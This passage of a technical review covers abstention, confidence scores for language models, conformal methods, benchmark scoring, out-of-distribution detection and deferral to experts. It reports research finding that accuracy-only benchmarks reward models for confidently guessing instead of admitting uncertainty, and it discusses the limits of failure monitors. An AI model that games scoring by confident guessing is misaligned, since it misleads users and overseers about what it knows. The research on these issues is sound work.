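El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, under strict conditions, a system can guarantee that it never errs on the cases it answers. Suppose the price of brackets falls whenever warehouses are at least k percent full and rises otherwise, where k is an unknown whole number. In the records, the price always rose when warehouses were at most 60 percent full and always fell when they were at least 70 percent full, so k could be any whole number from 61 to 70. The system answers only where all ten possible rules agree. It forecasts a rise when warehouses are at most 60 percent full and a fall when they are at least 70 percent full, and it abstains in between. These forecasts can't be wrong, because one of the ten rules is the true one.

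El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other error-free strategy can answer more cases than this one. When the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of cases it has to decline shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training cases. This isn't guaranteed when there are infinitely many candidates, and for some data distributions, a system that must never err has to abstain on every case.

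The proof assumes that the records contain no noise, that the true rule is among the candidates, and that old and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Later work relaxed the first two conditions. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, showed that a system free to abstain can match the best candidate rule on the cases it answers, even if that rule is imperfect. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts from a trained neural network and picks a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate under a chosen limit. In one set of tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the guarantee held with 99.9 percent probability.

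These results all assume a single distribution, though some later theory allows arbitrary test data. If a tariff reverses the relation between full warehouses and price cuts, the ten candidate rules still agree wherever they agreed before, and every forecast the error-free strategy gives is wrong.

### Getting a confidence number from a language model

Researchers have to construct a confidence score for a language model because it builds an open-ended answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. An image classifier, by contrast, chooses from a fixed list of labels and assigns each a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 30 methods of constructing a confidence score for language models.

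The most direct method multiplies the *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model gave to each token in its answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so a common variant averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Both scores measure how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to "the price will fall," 0.35 to "expect a drop" and 0.25 to "the price will rise." The most likely sentence scores only 0.40, although the two sentences that predict a fall have a combined probability of 0.75.

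Later training can also distort these probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after *pretraining*, when it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good answers.

*Semantic entropy* addresses the wording problem. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. The usual way to calculate entropy is to multiply each probability by its logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. The entropy is 1.08 for the three sentences above and 0.56 for their two meanings. It would be zero if every answer meant the same thing. A simpler method ignores the token probabilities and counts how many sampled answers agree.

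Repeated sampling works well for detecting errors when a model is guessing, because its answers tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Sampling works less well when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. The same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," though the correct answer is 1. After the tariff, a purchasing assistant could likewise wrongly forecast a fall ten times out of ten.

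Disagreement among answers can also mislead. A model asked to name a company that sells steel brackets might give ten different correct answers, and the high entropy would look like ignorance. Kang and colleagues distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in the question or the data, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more training data.

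A user who sees only a model's text can ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but Kang and colleagues caution that the biases that produced an answer may also affect the model's judgment of it. The overconfident forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied may be an example.

Probes of internal activations don't rely on what the model says, but they require access to the model's internals and usually a set of answers that people have already marked right or wrong. Kang and colleagues find that methods trained on such marked answers perform strongly but can be hard to transfer to other subjects or models. Consistent with this, Sarfati and colleagues' probe made larger errors on questions from a new source. Methods that don't need marked answers tend to be less accurate but more robust to such shifts.

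All five methods compute their scores from a model whose training ended before the tariff, and none uses the outcomes of the forecasts. Unless the tariff leaves some trace in the input, there is no reason to expect the scores to change.

### Conformal abstention

A score doesn't have to be a true probability to help a system decide when to abstain. *Conformal* methods take any score and use a set of marked examples to find a threshold that keeps errors under a limit.

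Suppose an engineer wants a model to give wrong answers to at most 5 percent of all questions. The engineer runs the model on 999 questions with known answers and records each confidence score and whether the answer was right. The engineer then sets the lowest threshold at which the model would have answered at most 49 of those questions wrongly. This allows for the next, unseen question to be a 50th error, which would make 50 errors in 1,000 questions, or 5 percent.

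This works if the 1,000 questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. At most 50 of them lead to errors, and the new question is as likely as any other to be one of those, so the chance of an error on it is at most 5 percent. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) accordingly describes the calibration questions and answers as a sample from the true data distribution.

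This procedure limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. In the 1,000-case example, a model that answers only the upper group makes errors on 3 percent of all cases, although its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, is 5 percent.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies the idea to language models. The model answers a question several times and judges how similar its answers are, and that similarity becomes the score. The method kept the error rate within its limit on several sets of factual questions. It abstained much less often than methods based on token probabilities on a set with long answers, and did about as well as they did on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

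Exchangeability fails in all three of the purchasing assistant's hard cases. Forecasts made after the tariff aren't exchangeable with earlier ones. A supplier who knows which conditions fool the assistant can choose the cases it faces, and an unusually large order changes the outcome being forecast. An engineer who calibrated on the 1,000 cases before the change would set the threshold between 0.60 and 0.95 to meet the 5 percent limit. With that threshold, the system would answer 18 percent of all cases wrongly after the change.

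### How scoring rewards guessing

A model with a confidence score may still answer when the score is low. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward models for guessing. In the paper, a *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood.

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text. That text includes many facts, such as people's birthdays, that the model can't work out from patterns, and some appear only once, perhaps in a single obituary. They prove that even if the training text contains no errors, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate at a rate at least close to the share of these facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They stress that a finished product need not hallucinate. For example,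 a system that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know," would never hallucinate.

Further training could teach a model to abstain on facts it has not learned, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Any guess that could be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A birthday guessed at random, for example, is right about once in 365 tries. In Chow's terms, these tests penalize abstaining as much as an error, so d is 1 and the threshold is 0. Developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models, which favors models that guess.

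Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 percent of the questions, got 16.0 percent right and got 20.8 percent wrong. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8 percent right, against 20.2 percent for o4-mini,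 so its lower accuracy had come from declining to guess.

### A penalty for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. The instruction includes the scoring rule, under which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 when t is 0.9.

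A model that answers with confidence p earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average. Abstaining earns 0 points, so answering scores higher when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

This is Chow's rule with threshold t. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. If we rescale these losses so that a wrong answer loses 1 unit, abstaining loses 1 − t units. This is Chow's d, so his threshold of 1 − d equals t. The penalties in the experiments by Wang and colleagues follow the same rule.

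Test designers have long penalized wrong answers, including on some national exams. Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalty in the question, and to do this in mainstream benchmarks, not only in special tests for hallucination. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess or abstain depending on how much harm an error would do.

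The 2026 paper tested how this would change the ranking of systems, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a safeguard in which each model answered twice, checked the two answers for consistency, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, including from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

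The experiment shows that a leaderboard with stated penalties would rank the more cautious system higher. It does not test whether training for such a leaderboard would produce models that also abstain well in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers. A penalty also can't correct a model's confidence. In the 1,000-case example, a system that followed a threshold of 0.9 perfectly would keep answering the upper group after the change.

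### Whether benchmarks have changed

Some newer benchmarks penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, cites the argument of Kalai and colleagues as a reason for doing so. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and declining to answer has no penalty, so the implied confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Anthropic reported a similar net score for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the 2026 paper. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

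The change is far from widespread. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues still described accuracy as the dominant headline score, though their survey of benchmarks used leaderboards from June 2025. Developers often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although its creators intended otherwise.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. By spring 2026, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with a net score of 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. In an Artificial Analysis snapshot from that period, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 percent, but it came third on the net score because it also answered about 37 percent of the questions incorrectly.

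The best scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more since spring than the rise in scores indicates.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives a rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the earlier version. On v1.1, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4 percent. The two versions have different questions, but a drop this large probably reflects a real change in how often Google's models abstain. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge,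 though. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8 percent, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

Claude Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9 percent without a full answer. So when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. It may still be following Chow's rule, because with a threshold of 0.5, a model that is 60 percent sure should answer even though it will be wrong 40 percent of the time.

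## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A confidence score describes a system's answer. Engineers can also score the input and have the system abstain when the input looks unlike its training data, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a language model trained to summarize news articles that receives a cooking recipe. The model may confidently write nonsense, whereas a system with a detector could notify the user that it can't provide a summary.

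Most research uses images, and the unfamiliar inputs usually belong to classes absent from the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also offers a broader definition that covers inputs "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize." This is closer to the idea of a regime the system handles well, but the common methods do not measure whether a model can generalize to an input.

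### Three ways to score an input

The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence. In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed scoring each input by the highest probability that an image classifier gives to any class. A photograph counts as familiar if the classifier gives it a 98 percent probability of showing a cat, and as unfamiliar if the probability is split between cat and dog. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), newer methods have rarely beaten this one by much.

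A second family of methods measures how far an image is from the training data. Before a neural network picks a class, it turns the image into a list of numbers called *features*, which are usually similar for images of the same class. These methods score a new image by the distance from its features to the center of the nearest class. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. For example, if bracket prices in a firm's records differ by a few cents and order sizes by thousands, a price that is a dollar off counts as further from the norm than an order that is a hundred brackets off.

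The third family estimates density. A *generative model* learns how likely each possible input is, and the detector flags the unlikely ones. This method can fail badly, even though it looks like the most principled choice. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model rated the house numbers as more likely than its own training data, so a density detector would have accepted them more readily. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, compared with 3.39 for the training photographs and 3.46 for new photographs of animals and vehicles.

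The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It did not happen in reverse, when a model trained on house numbers was tested on the animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how much the images in each collection vary. Suppose a firm's past orders average 1,000 brackets but vary widely. A bell curve fitted to them is highest at 1,000. If a faulty program then sends a hundred orders for exactly 1,000 brackets, each has a higher density than a typical real order, even though the past orders contain no such run of identical orders.

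### Novelty and regime

Suppose someone invents an operation, a ◇ b = 3a + b, and asks a language model for 4 ◇ (2 ◇ 5). The puzzle is new, but solving it takes only ordinary multiplication and addition, and a current model will very probably give the right answer, 23. A detector that flagged the puzzle as unlike the training data would be correct, but the model would have no good reason to abstain because of that flag.

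Suppose the purchasing assistant receives an email from the bracket supplier saying that steel costs have risen again and the current price is good only until Friday. The records contain thousands of similar emails, and most of the senders were telling the truth, so ordering before the deadline was usually wise. This supplier's costs haven't changed, but its sales manager has noticed that the assistant's firm orders quickly when it sees a deadline. The problem is outside the assistant's regime even though the text is ordinary. An honest supplier could have sent the same words, so no score computed from the text can distinguish the two cases.

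The inputs that are unlike a system's training data are sometimes also the ones it gets wrong. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. A detector that flagged those scans as unusual would have been useful even if it couldn't identify the disease.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes detecting a model's failures directly. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects all other inputs. The scope depends on the model, so an engineer who replaces the model also needs a different monitor, even if the training data stay the same. The puzzle is in scope, so the monitor should accept it. The email is harder to classify because the definition gives each input a single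 right answer, and the right answer here depends on who sent the email, so the monitor would need information beyond the email itself.

### Whether the methods answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors fail even at recognizing novelty, because they don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its known classes to choose, and a distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual.

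In one experiment, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95 percent accurate, but its features for dogs nearly overlapped its features for cats. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned to. The distance score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Confidence scores did not reliably separate photographs like the training data from unfamiliar ones. Familiar photographs that contained several objects got low confidence because more than one label was correct, and many unfamiliar photographs got high confidence. A threshold that passed 95 percent of familiar photographs also passed, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

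They found the same weakness in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, the model accepted more than 90 percent of the examples from each of two other datasets. This is only partly a failure, because one of the datasets, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, which a model that can do the task should accept.

Several obvious fixes did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "anything else" class whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice. Training a classifier to assign low confidence to a large set of outliers helped it catch more foreign images of some kinds, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images, which a user would still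 want it to classify correctly.

Another fix measures how much several plausible models disagree about an input. Adding training data of the familiar kind makes these models more alike, so they also disagree less about unfamiliar inputs, and detection gets worse. Detection improved slowly as models got larger, but even the largest model tested, trained on internet-scale data, left an error of more than 5 percent that no score based on its features could remove.

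Even a perfect density model can miss differences between familiar and foreign inputs, as Li and colleagues illustrate with two bell curves. Familiar values center on 0 and foreign values on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values assigns −2 and 2 the same density, so a detector based on density can't distinguish them, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. The detector's AUROC is about 0.86. Ranking larger values as more likely to be foreign gives 0.92, but an engineer would have to know something about the foreign values to choose that rule.

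A score that is a poor test of where an input came from can still help predict mistakes. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat a language model's choice of each next token as a classification and adapt out-of-distribution detection methods to it. Their detectors need no extra training, use only one sampled answer, and were good at finding hallucinations in reasoning tasks.

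Li and colleagues want engineers to decide first whether a model should cope with changed inputs or flag them, and then to develop methods for estimating how likely an input is to come from a different distribution. Those methods would work for the dogs but not for the email, because its text is as likely to come from an honest supplier as from a bluffing one.

### The same-past argument

The email suggests a more general argument that a system cannot recognize the limits of its regime:

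1. The detector learns from the same past as the system it monitors.
2. In the hardest cases, the input looks the way it did in the past, and what has changed is how the world responds.
3. A detector can separate two kinds of case only if something it observes differs between them.
4. In the hardest cases, therefore, the detector has no signal.

The third premise is close to a mathematical fact. If honest and bluffing suppliers send the same mix of emails, any score computed from those emails has the same distribution for both groups, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, however large the model.

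The second premise is often only partly true. If 60 percent of bluffers and 40 percent of honest suppliers mention a deadline, a detector that flags deadlines has an AUROC of 0.6, which is weak but better than chance. A tariff may also leave traces in the input, such as a new line on an invoice.

Language models also give reason to doubt the first premise, because their training text describes situations that their users have never met. An assistant built on a language model may have no record of a bluffing supplier, but its training text probably included negotiation manuals and accounts of trade wars. If the prompt mentions that the supplier knows the firm's deadlines, the model can recognize a reason for suspicion that a classifier trained only on invoices would miss. But when an honest supplier and a bluffing one send the same email in the same circumstances, the training text can provide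 only a base rate. If one in three such emails is a bluff and the assistant treats them all with caution, the firm will check two honest suppliers for every bluffer it catches.

The argument also assumes that the detector learns nothing after training. In use, it could learn from outcomes, because a run of wrong forecasts is evidence of a change even if every input looked normal. But this evidence comes after the first losses, and it doesn't help with a decision the firm makes only once. Sometimes the firm never gets the evidence at all. If it orders by Friday, it doesn't find out whether the price would really have gone up on Monday, so it could fall for the same bluff for years and record each order as a success.

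Finally, when the input doesn't contain enough information to tell two cases apart, a system can act to get more. The assistant could ask the supplier to forward the steel mill's notice of the price increase. If 90 percent of honest suppliers can do so and 20 percent of bluffers send something convincing, the responses would give an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for the emails alone. The request works because honest suppliers can meet it more easily than bluffers can, and it would stop working if bluffers learned to forge notices. Other probes are too expensive or change the situation they are meant to test.

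So the argument holds for detectors that score one input at a time and never learn the outcome, which describes most of the methods above. It doesn't show that a system with background knowledge, feedback and the ability to ask questions must fail to recognize its limits, although it explains why such a system may have to spend resources to get the information.

### When detection is possible

Researchers have proved several results about what detectors can and cannot do. They differ mainly in what the detector gets to observe.

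In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues consider a detector trained only on familiar data. They call detection *learnable* if some procedure's error rate gets arbitrarily close to the best possible as the training data grow, whichever unfamiliar data from a specified set of possibilities turn up later. If that set includes every possibility, detection is not learnable.

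The difficulty comes from overlap, meaning inputs that could be either familiar or foreign. Suppose warehouses were 80 percent full on many days both before and after the tariff. The detector makes fewer errors by accepting such days if one case in ten comes from after the tariff, but by rejecting them if nine in ten do. The old records contain no cases from after the tariff, so we can't tell from them which proportion applies. Fang and colleagues define foreign data as members of new classes, so their result doesn't strictly cover a tariff, but the same reasoning holds.

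Detection can be learnable if a clear gap separates familiar inputs from foreign ones and the detector can choose from a suitable set of rules. A photograph of a handwritten digit among photographs of animals is a plausible example of such a gap. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm works in every setting, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends their results to detectors judged by AUROC.

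Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic and show that several of its negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which roughly lets the amount of training data needed vary by problem. But no amount of training data would let a detector distinguish between two identical emails.

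Goldwasser and colleagues' system learns from labeled training cases and then receives a whole batch of test cases at once, without the answers. An adversary who knows everything about the trained classifier can choose the batch, but the system can abstain on individual cases. With enough data, it makes few errors on the batch and rarely abstains on cases that resemble its training data.

The guarantee requires that the system can abstain and that it examines inputs in a batch. If it couldn't abstain, it would have to guess about inputs far from anything it has seen. It needs the batch to catch an attacker who keeps sending one input that it gets wrong, because each copy looks normal alone and a thousand copies stand out only when examined together.

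The procedure first fits a rule to the training data. It then looks for a second rule that almost always agrees with the first on the training cases but often disagrees with it on the batch of new inputs. The system abstains wherever the two rules disagree, and it repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simpler version on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on lowercase letters and gave it batches that contained either capitals or many copies of letters it had misclassified. The system was highly accurate on the inputs it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals or repeated copies.

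The system has no general limit on how much of a batch it will reject, and it may have to reject everything if the batch is completely different from the training data. The guarantee also assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a change in the law could alter which images are illegal, but they don't address such changes. A tariff is a change of this kind, and it can make the procedure fail, just as it makes the error-free strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener fail.

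Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for one common kind of attack, detecting an altered input is almost as hard as classifying it correctly. In this attack, someone alters an ordinary input by no more than a fixed distance. A detector withstands the attack if it classifies the original input correctly and, for every altered version, either classifies it correctly or flags it as suspicious. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never abstains and withstands alterations of half the size.

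Suppose the true warehouse reading is 60 percent, and the detector withstands changes of up to 4 points. It is right at 60 and never gives a wrong answer between 56 and 64, though it may reject a reading. An attacker changes the reading to 62, and the detector rejects it. The new classifier searches within 2 points of 62, from 60 to 64, for a reading that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that reading. It's sure to find one because 60 is in the range, and the answer is sure to be right because the whole range lies within 4 points of 60. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

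The search would take far too long to be practical for images. The theorem is more useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the reported results for 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Later tests completely broke many such detectors. The theorem covers only limited changes to ordinary inputs, but a bluffing supplier has many more options.

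Waiting for more data doesn't always work either. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, in *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning*, study systems that change over time according to a fixed but unknown rule, such as an oscillator or a flowing liquid. The task is to find the basic patterns of growth, decay and oscillation in the system's behavior from observations. (In technical terms, these make up the spectrum of its Koopman operator.)

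Colbrook and colleagues constructed classes of systems in which no algorithm can always find these patterns from data alone, even if the data are perfect and unlimited. Even algorithms that make random choices cannot guarantee more than a 50 percent chance of success on every system in such a class.

In some systems, averages settle so slowly that an algorithm can't determine when it has enough data. In others, it can't distinguish temporary behavior from lasting behavior. The buyer who kept paying a dollar for 25-cent items had a similar problem, since the high prices might have been temporary. A University of Cambridge article on the work suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots make up facts in long answers, but this is conjecture, since the experiments concern systems such as fluids and sea ice.

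The obstacles can disappear if the user knows something about the system in advance. It is enough that the system behaves like an idealized machine without friction and that the user knows a limit on how much small differences in the current state can change the next one. For such systems, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the right patterns as data accumulate and calculates an error bound for each pattern it reports. A user can then keep the patterns with small bounds and discard the rest.

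They tested this approach on monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. A standard method produced many patterns that were artifacts, and they used the error bounds to pick out 17 reliable ones. For two to six months ahead, forecasts built from verified patterns were more accurate than those of IceNet, a deep-learning model, and SEAS5, a leading physical model. The new model took less than a second to train on a laptop, while IceNet takes more than a day on a graphics processor.

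Of the methods here, this comes closest to a system that checks whether it is within its regime, because it tests its own output rather than how familiar the input looks. It still relies on the rule staying the same. The ice shrank over those decades, but slowly and steadily enough for the algorithm to represent the decline as one of its patterns. A tariff changes the rule itself, so an error bound calculated from older data would not cover what happens next.

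## Learning to defer to a person or a stronger model

When the purchasing assistant abstains from a forecast, the firm still has to decide whether to buy brackets this week. In practice, the case goes elsewhere, perhaps to an experienced buyer or a larger AI model, and they make mistakes too. A rule for abstaining doesn't account for those mistakes. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that train a system to take them into account.

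*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea with a two-stage system, in which a model either makes the final prediction or passes the case to a decision maker, who may have information the model lacks. Training minimizes the error of the whole system, which is the model's error on the cases it keeps plus the decision maker's error on the cases it passes on. Ordinary abstention replaces the decision maker's error with a fixed penalty, so it is a special case of deferring in which the decision maker's loss is the same on every case.

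Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If it deferred based only on its own uncertainty, it would pass all of these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. For illnesses the doctor diagnoses well, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

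### The deferral rule

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives when a system should hand a case over. Let p be the model's chance of being right, q the expert's chance of being right on cases that look the same to the system, and c the loss from asking, where an error has a loss of 1. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − p, and deferring has one of 1 − q + c. The system should therefore defer when q − c is larger than p.

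If a wrong forecast costs the manufacturer $1,000 and the buyer's time costs $50, c is 0.05. If the expert is never wrong, q is 1, and the rule is to defer when p is below 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, with the cost of asking in place of the penalty for abstaining.

Suppose the model has a 70 percent chance of being right about a price and the buyer has a 60 percent chance. A system that abstains below 80 percent would decline the case. But if the firm passes 100 such cases to the buyer, it can expect 40 errors instead of 30, and it also pays for the buyer's time. The difficulty of a case is therefore not enough reason to defer it. Deferring can also be worthwhile when the model is already reliable. If the model is right 95 percent of the time and someone else is right 99 percent of the time, the firm should defer as long as asking costs less than 4 percent of what an error costs.

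Now suppose a tariff has cut the model's chance of being right to 0.50, while its confidence is still 0.90, and the buyer is right 75 percent of the time. The system compares 0.90 with 0.75 and keeps the case. Over 100 such cases, the model makes about 50 errors, while the buyer would have made about 25. The rule gives the wrong answer because it uses the model's confidence as the value of p. With the true value, deferring would have been worthwhile at any cost of asking below 0.25.

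But the rule depends only on which of the two numbers is higher. If the buyer's record before the tariff had been 0.95, the system would have deferred all along, and it would still be right to defer after both had become less accurate. A change of regime leads to a wrong decision when it reverses which of the two is more accurate but the system's estimates stay in the old order.

Deferral can help even when a system can't tell two cases apart, as with the identical emails from honest and bluffing suppliers. If one in three is a bluff, an assistant that believes them all is right 67 percent of the time. A buyer who can phone the steel mill might be right 90 percent of the time. The assistant should then defer every such email if a call costs less than 23 percent of what a mistake costs, even though it doesn't know which ones are bluffs. But it needs a record of how well the buyer judges these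 emails, which the firm won't have if it never finds out who was bluffing.

### How a system learns the rule

Engineers train the system by minimizing a smoother quantity, called a *surrogate loss*, instead of its error count. A tiny adjustment to the system's settings usually changes no decision, and a slightly larger one can flip a case from right to wrong, so the error count has no slope for the training procedure to follow.

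Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss treats deferral as one more possible answer. For the bracket forecast, the model divides a total of 1 among "fall", "no fall" and "defer". The loss on each training case is −log(share given to the correct answer), plus −log(share given to "defer") if the expert got that case right. The system chooses the option with the largest share.

In cases where the price falls 70 percent of the time and the buyer is right 60 percent of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the shares are proportional to 0.70, 0.30 and 0.60. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.60, gives shares of 0.44 for "fall", 0.19 for "no fall" and 0.38 for "defer", so the system forecasts a fall. If the price falls half the time and the buyer is right 75 percent of the time, the shares are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, so the system defers. In both cases, minimizing the surrogate leads to the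 decision that the deferral rule requires.

A surrogate with this property is *consistent*. More exactly, as a system's surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, its true deferral loss must approach its own lowest possible value. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that this definition assumes training can choose any function, while real training chooses from a limited set, such as neural networks of a certain size. They also want training on a surrogate to produce a perfect system whenever the limited set contains one, which training on Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate does not always do. For systems with several experts, Mao and colleagues constructed surrogates that meet this stricter condition and, for some of these, proved bounds on how far the true loss can be from the lowest achievable within the set.

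These guarantees, like those for selective prediction, hold only for the distribution that produced the training cases, so they don't apply when the regime changes.

The model and the deferral rule can be trained together or one after the other, and Mozannar and Sontag show why the choice matters. In their example, the cases form two groups, the expert is always right on the larger group, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. A model trained alone has to fit one line to both groups, and probably separates the answers well in neither. Training it together with the deferral rule allows it to fit the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one. A firm that rents a finished language model can't retrain it this way, so it has to train the deferral rule afterward.

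With several experts, the system compares its own p with each expert's q − c and picks the largest. If the model is at 0.70, a junior buyer at 0.78 with a cost of 0.02, and an outside analyst at 0.90 with a cost of 0.20, the case should go to the junior buyer. This requires a good estimate of every expert's accuracy. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) found that with a surrogate like the one above, an error in one expert's estimate can spread to the others, because all the options share a single total. Scoring each option separately avoids this in theory, though the paper's experiments showed trade-offs.

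### Teaching a language model when to delegate

Most of this theory concerns classifiers with a fixed list of answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it themselves (SELF-SOLVE) or send it to a stronger system (DELEGATE).

To create training labels, they had each model attempt every question five times. A math question got the label SELF-SOLVE if at least one answer was correct. A science question needed at least three correct answers, because the science questions were multiple choice and lucky guesses were more likely. They used four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion.

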